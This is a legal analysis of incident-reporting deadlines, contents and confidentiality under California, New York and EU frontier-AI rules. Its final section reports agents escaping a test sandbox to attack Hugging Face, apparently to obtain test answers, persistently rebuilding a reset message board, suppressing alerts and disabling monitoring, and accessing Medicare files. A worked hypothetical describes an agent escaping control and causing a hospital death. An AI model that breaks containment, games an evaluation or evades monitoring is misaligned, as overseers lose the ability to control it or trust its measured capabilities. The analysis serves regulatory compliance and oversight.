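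The period starts when the developer discovers the danger, which may be long after it discovered the incident. The statutory paragraph that sets this deadline does not include New York's reasonable-belief test, so a company with facts that merely suggest a continuing danger could argue that it has not discovered one yet. That argument would be weak after a second death. A developer that suspects people are about to die should call the police before working out whether it has "discovered" the danger in the legal sense.

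The emergency duty applies only to a critical safety incident, and stolen weights do not count as one until somebody is hurt. Even if the developer learns that the thieves will use the model in a lethal attack tomorrow, neither state's emergency rule requires it to warn anybody. The duty would arise only if the danger continued after the first casualty.

Lawyers and officials have taken two views of how the emergency notice relates to the ordinary report. One is that the notice replaces the report. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, developers have 15 days "unless the incident presents an imminent threat", in which case they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* similarly says that the timeline "shortens to 24 hours for both laws". Both statutes make the ordinary duty "subject to" the emergency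 paragraph, which gives this view some support.

On the other view, the developer must make both the 24-hour disclosure and the 72-hour report. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a news report based on the DFS office's web page, states that the emergency notice does not replace the 72-hour report. National Law Review calls the 24-hour disclosure a separate requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to prepare for the 72-hour filing and "potentially" the 24-hour one.

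The second view is much more convincing. "Subject to" settles which paragraph prevails if they conflict, but these two don't conflict, because a developer can telephone the police on Saturday and file with the DFS office on Monday. The notice and the report also go to different authorities for different purposes. If the notice replaced the report, Cal OES and the DFS office might never hear directly from developers about the most dangerous incidents, and their yearly summaries could omit them. A developer should therefore submit both the notice and the report in each state. The argument is slightly weaker in California, where the committee analysis suggests otherwise, but filing an unnecessary report takes little effort.

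One emergency notice may be enough for both California and New York. Each law requires notice to an authority that is appropriate to the incident, but that authority doesn't have to belong to the state. If attackers in Chicago are using a stolen model, a single call to the FBI could be enough. If the danger is in Germany, the appropriate authority is more likely to be the German police.

Both paragraphs end with the words "as required by law", which probably mean that the developer must also follow other laws on whom to notify. A developer could also read them as limiting the duty to cases where another law already requires disclosure, but each paragraph would then add almost nothing.

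### What must follow the initial report

In California and New York, a developer that discovers more information after its initial report "may" file an amended one. It has no duty to do so and no deadline, although the DFS office could add one in New York.

Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one while an incident is unresolved, with updates and any required information that was missing. A final report is due no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in its reports on the first, but it must keep to the first incident's deadlines.

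Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved only once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. An incident can therefore remain unresolved after the immediate harm has stopped. This test is hard to meet when weights are stolen, because the signatory cannot recall a file that others may have copied. The words "if possible" mean it does not have to rectify harm that nobody can undo, but it must still mitigate the remaining risk, so it could be sending reports every four weeks for a long time.

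### Counting hours and days

A 72-hour deadline ends at the same moment in every time zone. A developer in San Francisco that forms a reasonable belief at 16:00 on a Tuesday has until 16:00 on Friday, which is 19:00 in New York. The deadline falls at a different local time of day only if the clocks change during the 72 hours. For example, a period that starts in California at 16:00 on Friday 12 March 2027 ends at 17:00 on Monday, because the clocks there move forward that Sunday.

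Deadlines in days are harder to calculate because they depend on whether the first day counts, when the last day ends and how weekends are treated. SB 53, the RAISE Act's reporting section and the Code's measure on deadlines contain no rules on these points, so the answers have to come from general law.

California's general rule for statutory periods excludes the first day and includes the last. Under the Government Code, a document due at a state agency on a Saturday, Sunday or holiday may be filed on the next business day. A 15-day period that ends on a Saturday should therefore run until Monday. Weekends in the middle of the period still count.

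New York's General Construction Law also extends a period that ends on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, but it refers to periods "computed from a certain day", whereas the RAISE Act's 72 hours run from a particular moment. A developer whose deadline falls on Sunday could argue that it has until Monday, but relying on this would be unwise, because the legislature could have written "three business days" if it had wanted to exclude weekends. The DFS office can settle the point by regulation.

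The EU's general rules for counting deadlines are in Regulation 1182/71. A period counted in days starts the day after the event that triggers it and runs until midnight on its last day. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period ends on the next working day. Any period of two days or more must also include at least two working days, which could double the Code's two-day deadline over a weekend.

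The regulation probably does not govern the Code. It applies to legal acts of the EU's institutions, such as the AI Act, whereas independent experts drafted the Code and companies choose whether to sign it. The Commission's endorsement does not make the Code a legal act. A signatory could argue that the regulation applies by analogy, since companies use the Code to show compliance with an EU law, and the AI Office might well agree. Until the Office confirms this, a signatory should count every calendar day and expect no extension for weekends.

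Time zones affect deadlines counted in days more than those counted in hours. Late on a Friday afternoon in California, it is already Saturday in Brussels, so counting by calendar date can give two different deadlines. Counting each day as 24 hours from the moment of awareness avoids this problem.

### A theft and a death in January 2027

At 16:00 Pacific time on Friday 8 January 2027, a developer has good reason to believe that attackers stole its model's weights and used them in an attack that killed someone. It did not know about the theft before then. The developer has signed the Code, and its model is available in New York. It is then 19:00 in New York and 01:00 on Saturday in Brussels.

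The cautious dates below count each day as 24 hours, include weekends and allow no extension. For California, they also treat an incident as discovered once the developer has good reason to believe it happened. The dates in the last column follow the general rules on days and weekends, and those for the Code are calculated assuming that Regulation 1182/71 applies and the developer counts in Brussels time.

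| Report | Cautious deadline, Pacific time | Deadline under the general rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice in both states, if the developer also discovers on Friday at 16:00 that the danger continues | Saturday 9 January, 16:00 | No change |
| Code, if the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Sunday 10 January, 16:00 | End of Tuesday 12 January in Brussels |
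| New York | Monday 11 January, 16:00 | No change |
| Code, for the theft of the weights | Wednesday 13 January, 16:00 | End of Thursday 14 January in Brussels |
| Code, for the death | Monday 18 January, 16:00 | End of Tuesday 19 January in Brussels |
| California | Saturday 23 January, 16:00 | End of Monday 25 January |

If there is no continuing danger and no damage to infrastructure, New York's report is due first, on Monday. The report to the AI Office is due on Wednesday because the theft triggers the five-day limit. A compliance officer who considered only the death would allow ten days and file five days late. California's report is due last. Its cautious deadline falls on a Saturday, so the developer should file by Friday 22 January.

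A formal determination on Wednesday 13 January would not change New York's deadline, which would have passed two days earlier. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on that Wednesday and so had until 28 January.

Now suppose the attack also destroyed power station equipment that will take years to replace, and the developer knew this on Friday. The report to the AI Office would be due first, at 16:00 on Sunday in California (01:00 on Monday in Brussels), 24 hours before New York's. But the Code has no rule for counting the period. If Regulation 1182/71 applied, the period would have to include two working days and would end at the end of Tuesday in Brussels, which is 15:00 on Tuesday in California. New York's report would then be due 23 hours before the AI Office's.

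If the developer also discovers on Friday that the attackers are preparing to strike again, the emergency notice is due first, at 16:00 on Saturday. If it discovers this at noon on Sunday instead, the notice is due at noon on Monday, four hours before New York's report. If it learns of the threat only on 20 January, it has until the same time on 21 January to alert an appropriate authority, even though the DFS office and the AI Office will already have their reports.

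The dates would also change if the developer had learned of the theft earlier. Suppose its security team discovered on 14 December 2026 that somebody had copied the weights, but found no sign of injury. California would not have required a report, and New York's act was not yet in force. But if the Code covers a serious breach that has caused no further harm, the initial report to the AI Office would have been due on 19 December. The death in January would not restart that period, so the developer would have to file at once and explain the delay.

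On the original facts, if the developer files its initial report to the AI Office on Wednesday 13 January, intermediate reports are due by 10 February and 10 March while the incident remains unresolved. If it resolves the incident on 12 March, its final report is due by 11 May.

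## Who receives the reports, what they contain and who else may see them

A developer that must report an incident in the EU, California and New York does so through three separate channels, and no authority has to forward its copy to the other two. California and New York require only a few lines of text, while the Code of Practice requires a series of reports that ends with an analysis of why the model failed. The public will see very little of what developers report, but other parts of government may see much more, and a court can order a developer to hand over its own copy.

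### The portals in California and New York

Cal OES receives reports through a secure online portal, which developers and members of the public can use to report incidents confidentially, according to the agency's web page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An official who reads about an incident with an internal model can therefore check the developer's latest summary.

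The DFS office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register before the act takes effect. Incident reports will also go through a secure portal, according to Infobae. Each registration must name three people who can answer questions from DIGIT or other government bodies, so officials will know whom to call about an unclear report.

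Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but they don't have to register. The portal requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A small developer should therefore find out how to get access before it has anything to report. Otherwise it may spend part of its 72 hours setting up an account.

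The office's first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, was appointed only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the act. The office can make rules, but National Law Review's guide, published after the portal opened, describes guidance from the department and no proposed regulation. Developers should therefore prepare the contents the act lists and check for new rules before they file.

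### The AI Office, national authorities and the police

In the EU, Article 55 does not specify when a national authority should receive a copy of the report to the AI Office. The sensible test is whether that authority may need to act on the incident. If a model disrupts hospitals in one country, for example, the authority there may need to warn other hospitals before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

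The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, with fields that follow the Code. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission issued it in PDF and Word and hoped it would make reports more consistent. A developer that has not signed the Code can also use the template, and probably should, because it would otherwise have to justify its own format.

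In September 2025, the European Commission issued a separate draft template for high-risk systems under Article 73, which developers should take care not to use by mistake.

California and New York provide no portal or form for the 24-hour emergency disclosure. The developer chooses an appropriate authority and decides what to tell it. If that is the police, they will mainly want to know who is in danger, where they are and whether the developer can still stop the model.

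### Four items and nine

California and New York prescribe the same four items for an incident report:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The Code requires nine pieces of information. As act legal explain in their note on the template, the first seven belong in the initial report: the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. A later report can add the other two, which are a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

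The developer has to report only what it knows. If it lacks some of the information for the initial report, it must record this. It can give approximate dates if the exact ones are unclear. The amount of detail should match the severity of the incident.

To see how one set of facts fits the three forms, suppose a developer's engineers use an agent to write software, and on Tuesday 2 February 2027 the agent escapes their control. It enters the network of a hospital in Lyon and shuts down the system that calculates drug doses. A patient dies the next day. The developer has signed the Code and offers the same model to customers in Europe and New York.

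| Fact in the developer's record | California and New York | Commission's template | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped on 2 February. Engineers shut it down on 4 February. | Date of the incident | Start and end dates | No, but the EU accepts approximate dates. |
| A patient in Lyon died on 3 February. | Short statement | Harm and victims | No |
| The developer lost control of the agent, and this caused the death. | Reasons the incident qualifies | No separate item. The facts go under the chain of events. | No |
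| The agent used a leaked password to enter the network and shut down the dosing system. | Short statement | Chain of events | No, but missing details can follow. |
| Engineers were using the agent to write the company's own software. | Internal use: yes | No separate item. It belongs in the chain of events. | No |
| The agent ran on a particular version of the model. | No separate item. The short statement can name it. | Model involved | No |
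| The developer has the agent's logs, and the hospital has network records. | Not required | Available evidence | No. A description is enough. |
| The developer has withdrawn network access from all similar agents. | Not required | Response | No, but later measures go in later reports. |
| Other hospitals with the same dosing system should change their passwords. | Not required | Recommendation to authorities | No, if the developer has one. |
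| The agent found the password in an old email because a filter failed. | Not required | Root cause analysis | Yes |
| Monitors had blocked two similar attempts in January. | Not required | Patterns and near misses | Yes |
| An engineer linked the agent to the death on 5 February. | Not required | Not among the nine items | The developer should keep it in its own record. |

Every deadline depends on what the developer knew and when, but surprisingly, as the last row shows, neither the states' four items nor the Code's nine include the date on which it learned of the incident. The state portals may have a field for it anyway, because the laws only set the minimum contents. A developer that reports on time has good reason to volunteer the date, and one that reports late will only delay being asked for it by leaving it out.

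The states' second item requires a legal argument, because the developer has to choose one of the four definitions and explain why the facts meet it. In the European report, the developer sets out the facts and the AI Office classifies them. The legal argument is easy to make for the death in Lyon. It is much harder when a model has deceived its developer and nobody has been hurt. The developer must then explain how the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which few companies will want to say about their own product.

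act legal also point out that one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The developer can solve this by writing the status and date at the top. Without them, an official who opens the file a year later might mistake an early guess for the developer's final conclusion.

### How secret the reports are

Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and those to the DFS office are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. If a journalist requests a report, the agency can refuse without showing that publication would cause harm. But an exemption generally allows an agency to withhold a document without requiring it to do so.

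The exemptions may not cover an emergency disclosure emailed to a city's police force, because both laws refer to reports submitted to Cal OES or the DFS office. Records laws usually have separate exemptions for police investigations, which may apply. A developer can limit the risk by giving the police what they need to protect people and disclosing trade secrets only through the portal.

Whether a model's use counts as internal may affect who can read a report inside the agency. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. New York has a similar rule limiting access to authorised personnel. Both rules appear next to the provisions on risk summaries, so they may apply only to those summaries, but SB 53's phrase "any reports" is broad enough to include a report on the agent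 in Lyon.

New York's drafters also seem to have cited the wrong section in the exemption for risk assessments. It refers to section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption to the summaries anyway, because the exemption would otherwise protect almost nothing. The reference for incident reports is correct.

The EU instead protects reports through Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. Article 55 applies this rule to any information obtained under it, including trade secrets. The authorities can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings.

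The AI Act does not exempt incident reports from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. It lets the Commission refuse a request if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An applicant could argue that there is one when a model has caused deaths and is still on sale. The Commission would probably release little while it was investigating, but it might have to decide passage by passage what to withhold. Neither Cal OES nor the DFS office has to review reports this way.

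### Which other authorities may receive a copy

Cal OES or California's attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients does not include other states or foreign governments.

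New York allows much wider sharing. The New York State Senate's text lets the DFS office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger. The office may, but need not, consider the risk to trade secrets. It could send a report to Cal OES, but Cal OES apparently could not send one to the DFS office except through the federal government. New York's wording does not exclude the European Commission either, although the legislature may not have had foreign authorities in mind.

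A state university might also count as a governmental entity. Infobae describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, that will help the DFS office review developers' safety frameworks. Incident reports would be very useful for that work because they show where a framework failed. The act seems to allow the office to share the reports with the centre, but a developer could reasonably ask that the centre follow the access restrictions that apply within the office.

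New York's act requires the DFS office to consider sending reports to the attorney general, the recipient that will worry developers most. The attorney general brings the cases for penalties and, according to National Law Review, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A developer's report may therefore reach lawyers who could sue the developer, and neither California nor New York gives developers immunity for what they report. This is a reason to write reports carefully but a poor reason to withhold them, since large developers can be punished for failing to report.

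A report can lose some of its protection from public disclosure when it is shared with another body. New York's exemption expressly covers copies that the DFS office sends to other bodies, but a state cannot exempt a document from federal law. If a federal agency receives a copy, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies, and the developer would have to rely on that law's exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information. In California, SB 53's exemption mentions only the Public Records Act, and a separate statute governs access to the Legislature's records.

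In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The idea suits New York, because the DFS office is part of a financial regulator and can share reports with almost any public body. California would find it harder to contribute, because SB 53 lists who may receive reports and a secure platform does not change that list.

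### Accounts from employees and the public

Members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents to Cal OES and the DFS office, which may review the public's reports but don't have to. New York's attorney general has a separate confidential channel for people who work in AI (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). In California, whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 are exempt from the Public Records Act, and Cal OES or the attorney general can pass them on in the same way as incident reports.

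A developer should therefore assume that an official can compare its report with someone else's. In the Lyon example, the developer's report might describe a sudden fault while an engineer tells the attorney general that the filter had been failing since December. The attorney general would then want to see the logs.

### What the public will learn

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report from New York's DFS office is due a year later. The office must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and may recommend changes to the act. Both agencies must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

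Both laws require the agencies to send these annual summaries to elected officials, but neither expressly requires publication. WRFA nevertheless describes New York's as a public report. The exemptions from the records laws cover developers' filings but not the summaries, so the public could probably obtain the summaries on request.

Removing companies' names will not always hide their identities. Only a handful of developers have trained a model above the threshold, and an incident that kills somebody will probably have been in the news. If California's summary mentions one loss of control that led to a death in a French hospital, anybody who followed the story will know which company was responsible. Aggregation works better for minor incidents, but both agencies may receive so few reports in a year that an annual total either tells readers almost nothing or lets them identify the incidents.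 For the rarest kinds of incident, the agencies could combine several years of reports.

The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish a similar summary of reports under Article 55. Europeans may therefore learn more about incidents with these models from California's government than from EU institutions.

### Different answers and real contradictions

Two reports contradict each other if their factual claims cannot both be true, not merely because two laws treat the same facts differently. If a chatbot encouraged a man to take his own life, its developer may report his death to the AI Office and file nothing with Cal OES, because EU and California law define reportable incidents differently. But if the developer tells the AI Office that the chatbot encouraged the man for weeks, and tells California's attorney general that it always directed him to a helpline, at least one statement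 is false.

The Code requires a developer to report once it reasonably suspects that its model caused a death. If the report describes only a suspicion, the developer can later deny in court that the model was the cause. If the report states that the model caused the death, that denial would contradict it, and the developer would have to explain what it had learned since.

A developer can also truthfully give different dates of awareness in different reports, because the tests differ. Suppose that in the Lyon example the developer suspected its agent on Friday 5 February, had enough facts for a reasonable belief on Saturday and confirmed the link the following Wednesday. It could give Friday as its date of awareness under the Code and Saturday under New York law. If it thinks California's period starts only with confirmation, it could give Wednesday there.

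The date a developer gives the AI Office should normally be no later than the date it gives New York. Otherwise, it would have to explain how it had grounds to believe something that it did not yet suspect. It can avoid most of this trouble by describing what happened without using the legal labels. For example, it could accurately write "On Friday an engineer matched the hospital's records to our agent's logs" in its reports to all three jurisdictions.

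Early reports will sometimes need correcting. Suppose the developer tells New York on Monday that one patient has died, learns of a second death on Tuesday, and reports both deaths to the AI Office on Wednesday. Neither report was false when the developer filed it, but New York's is now out of date. Because amended reports are optional in California and New York, a developer that did only the minimum would leave the old death toll on file in New York.

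The company should amend the New York report as soon as it learns of the second death, and say what changed and when it found out. The original report will remain, but the amendment will show that the difference came from new information. Otherwise, an official who later compared the two reports could suspect that the company had chosen what to tell each authority to suit itself.

Public statements are harder to manage, because a communications team often writes them before the investigation has got far. A statement can leave out details that are in a confidential report without contradicting it. For example, a blog post can mention only "a security incident involving one of our models" even if the report describes the agent in Lyon in detail. But a post that praises the company's safeguards for working as intended would contradict a report that describes a failed filter.

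Statements about overall risk need the most care. Suppose a developer tells Cal OES that its model's deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, then says in a transparency report a month later that the model's catastrophic risk is very low. Both statements can be true, because a very low risk can double and still be low. But a reader of the transparency report would naturally assume that the company knew of no such incident. The developer could describe the type of failure in general terms and explain why it still considers the risk low. California and New York both allow it to redact details from its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

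### When a wrong statement is unlawful

Under the same rule in California and New York, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. The rule is not limited to public statements, so it can apply to a confidential incident report.

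The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a developer manages it, does not cover every mistake in a report. If a developer writes that an incident began on 3 February when it began on 2 February, the error is probably not material and may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A claim that the company's monitors detected an escape within minutes, when they missed it for two days, is clearly about how the company manages that risk. A statement can also mislead by omission. A report that accurately describes how quickly engineers shut down an agent, but omits that the agent had copied itself elsewhere, would give officials a false picture of the danger.

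A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the developer tells New York on Monday that nobody was hurt. If the hospital had assured the developer of this, the statement was honest and reasonable, even if a death comes to light on Tuesday. If the developer had not contacted the hospital, the statement may have been honest, but it was hardly reasonable. It would have been safer to write that the developer knew of no injuries and had not yet contacted the hospital.

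The exemption depends on what the developer knew when it made the statement, so it will not protect a developer that repeats the claim after learning the truth. The law is less clear about a developer that leaves the old report uncorrected, but because amending the report is optional, silence alone is probably not a false statement. The developer takes a greater risk if officials ask about the incident and it refers them to the old report.

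Other laws can apply to deliberate lies. New York's penal law makes it an offence to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. It is a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, including in an emergency call to the FBI.

The EU has no identical ban for incident reports, but a provider that hides important facts would still fail to provide the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. The Commission may then formally request the missing information under Article 91, and it can fine the provider if the response is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

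### A report as evidence in court

act legal compare the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing with the EU's rules on breaches of personal data, under which a company that notifies a breach does not automatically face a penalty. A developer can therefore report a death to the AI Office without conceding that it broke the AI Act.

The Commission's assurance covers the act of reporting, but it does not prevent anybody from using the facts in the report. If the developer writes that its agent shut down the dosing system because a filter failed, the patient's family can use that description to argue that the company was negligent, even without an admission of wrongdoing. The assurance doesn't bind the judge who hears the case, and it certainly doesn't bind an American jury.

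SB 53's reporting section and the RAISE Act contain no rule that keeps reports out of evidence, and American courts generally admit a party's own statements against it. The public-records exemptions restrict what people can obtain from an agency, but in a lawsuit the family can seek the report from the developer itself. The developer could not easily claim that the report was a confidential communication with its lawyers, because it wrote the report for the government. It could ask the court to restrict who may read the report, which would protect its trade secrets but would not prevent the family's lawyers from using it.

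Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. The family could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the report as evidence.

Similar problems can arise in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. Claimants could well seek a developer's report to the AI Office or the records behind it.

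The root cause analysis is the most sensitive part, because it describes the safeguards that failed and the outputs that led to the harm. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, but many courts still admit the investigation that led to them. The developer should therefore report what it found and mark what remains uncertain, without saying who was to blame.

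A signatory of the Code that did not report an incident would still have evidence of it, because signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years, counted from the day they wrote it or the day of the incident, whichever is later. A family that obtained those records and found no report among them could ask in front of a jury why the company had not reported the incident.

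## What the agent incidents of 2026 reveal about the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. Public accounts of these incidents mention no deaths or injuries, so the incidents are hard to classify under laws that mostly define an incident by such harm. OpenAI reported the most serious one to the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Nothing public shows whether Cal OES received a report about any of them.

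### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

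Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and said it had contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. The next day it traced the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July.

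An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in some of it. California's law treats the two alike, but in the EU, whether OpenAI had to report may depend on the commercial model's role.

### California: only deception is left

Three of California's four categories do not fit the attack. The agents took code, not a frontier model's weights. OpenAI had lost control of them in the ordinary sense, but that category requires a death or bodily injury. The catastrophic risk category lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but even on the broad reading, this attack would qualify only if it carried a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Four copied repositories do not suggest such a risk.

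That leaves deception, which can be reportable even if it causes no harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the conditions for reporting deception and doubt that the attack met all of them.

The exclusion for evaluations is the easiest to address. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena therefore think it arguably does not apply. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could leave unreported any deception that occurred during a test of something else.

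It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They broke its rules, but breaking a rule does not necessarily involve deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may have used every available means of completing the task, and that in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference in August. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes from their talk that concealment was not the main problem. The agents had also been sharing information on an improvised message board, and when OpenAI reset it, a model rebuilt it within two days, which was persistent but not obviously deceptive.

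A better argument for deception rests on what the agents were looking for. Developers use cyber evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model passes with stolen answers, the developer gets a false measurement of what the model can do, and one could fairly call that subverting the developer's monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack did limited financial damage and hurt nobody, so they see only a remote connection to a mass-casualty event. This argument is less convincing, because the laws' list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes both a cyberattack without human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and both happened here on a small scale. OpenAI itself called the attack evidence that capable agents can now get round technical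 controls, and a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Having said this in public, OpenAI would struggle to tell Cal OES that the attack showed no increase in risk.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack in California, mainly because the evidence of deception is weak. But that depends on what the agents' logs contain, and Cal OES cannot read them unless someone alerts it to a possible incident. A report of a few lines would have taken OpenAI much less work than resolving the legal question.

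A later disclosure fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that its internally deployed agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Suppressing an alert also hides information from the developer, which is much closer to deception than escaping from a test environment. If this weakened a safeguard against one of the listed catastrophes, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it.

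New York's definition has the same wording, so the same doubts will arise there from January 2027.

### The EU: one released model and one unreleased

The attack does not clearly fit any of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Copying private code might count as serious harm to property, but Hugging Face still has the code. The attack also did not irreversibly disrupt anything. Customers' models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

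The incident fits the Code of Practice much better. The agents gained full administrative access to at least one production machine, and it is hard to see how that would not be a "serious cybersecurity breach". OpenAI has signed the Code, so the five-day limit would apply if such a breach is reportable on its own.

The harder problem is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. He calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

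One argument against applying the exemption in Article 2(8) is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a provider sets out to do to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test contained. A Commission official quoted by Euronews, as relayed by Hardwareluxx, said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. That would be a sensible rule, but it is unclear whether a court would read Article 2(8) that way.

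OpenAI may still have had to report the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. DW reported after the attack that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, and the exemption for testing before release no longer covers a model once it is on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, argues that OpenAI owed reporting duties for Sol because it was a released product available in Europe. This argument depends on whether Sol's part in the attack directly or indirectly led to the breach. It fails if Sol only ran alongside the research model, but even a small contribution could be enough if Sol found something that the other agents then used.

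OpenAI was therefore probably right to report the incident under the Code, whose signatories commit to reporting incidents throughout a model's life. It is doubtful that the Act alone required a report. Herbosch thinks the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. An attack involving no released model would be the obvious example.

### When the deadlines would have started

Under the Code, the reporting period could start on 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, or on 20 July, when it traced the attack to its agents. The later date is more natural, because the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The choice of date makes little difference here.

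| Deadline | Counted from 19 July | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours (if the act had been in force) | 22 July | 23 July |
| Code, five days | 24 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days (if the attack was reportable) | 3 August | 4 August |

On 21 July, OpenAI published an account of the attack, so by then it had enough facts for the short statement that California and New York require. New York's 72-hour deadline looks manageable for a company that knows what its agents have done.

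By 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had seen models under test reaching the internet, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company let the evaluation continue. That knowledge could not start a reporting deadline for an attack that happened seven weeks later. The May escapes were at most near misses, which a signatory should mention in a later report if they are connected to the incident.

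Hugging Face's statement of 16 July described an attack by an autonomous agent running on an unknown model. OpenAI knew that its own agents had been getting out, and the Code expects signatories to follow media reports, so OpenAI had good reason to search its logs that day. But the statement was probably not enough for a reasonable belief that one of OpenAI's agents was responsible, because other companies also had capable agents.

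### Slow detection and the Medicare files

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

California's law probably did not cover the incident, since there was no injury and no sign of deception. The Code might have covered it, if opening the files was a serious breach and harm outside the Union counts. If all three regimes had applied and OpenAI had reported to every authority on 10 September, it would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the Code's five-day deadline, even if it had learned of the access as late as 31 August. It would have met California's deadline if it had learned on 26 August or later.

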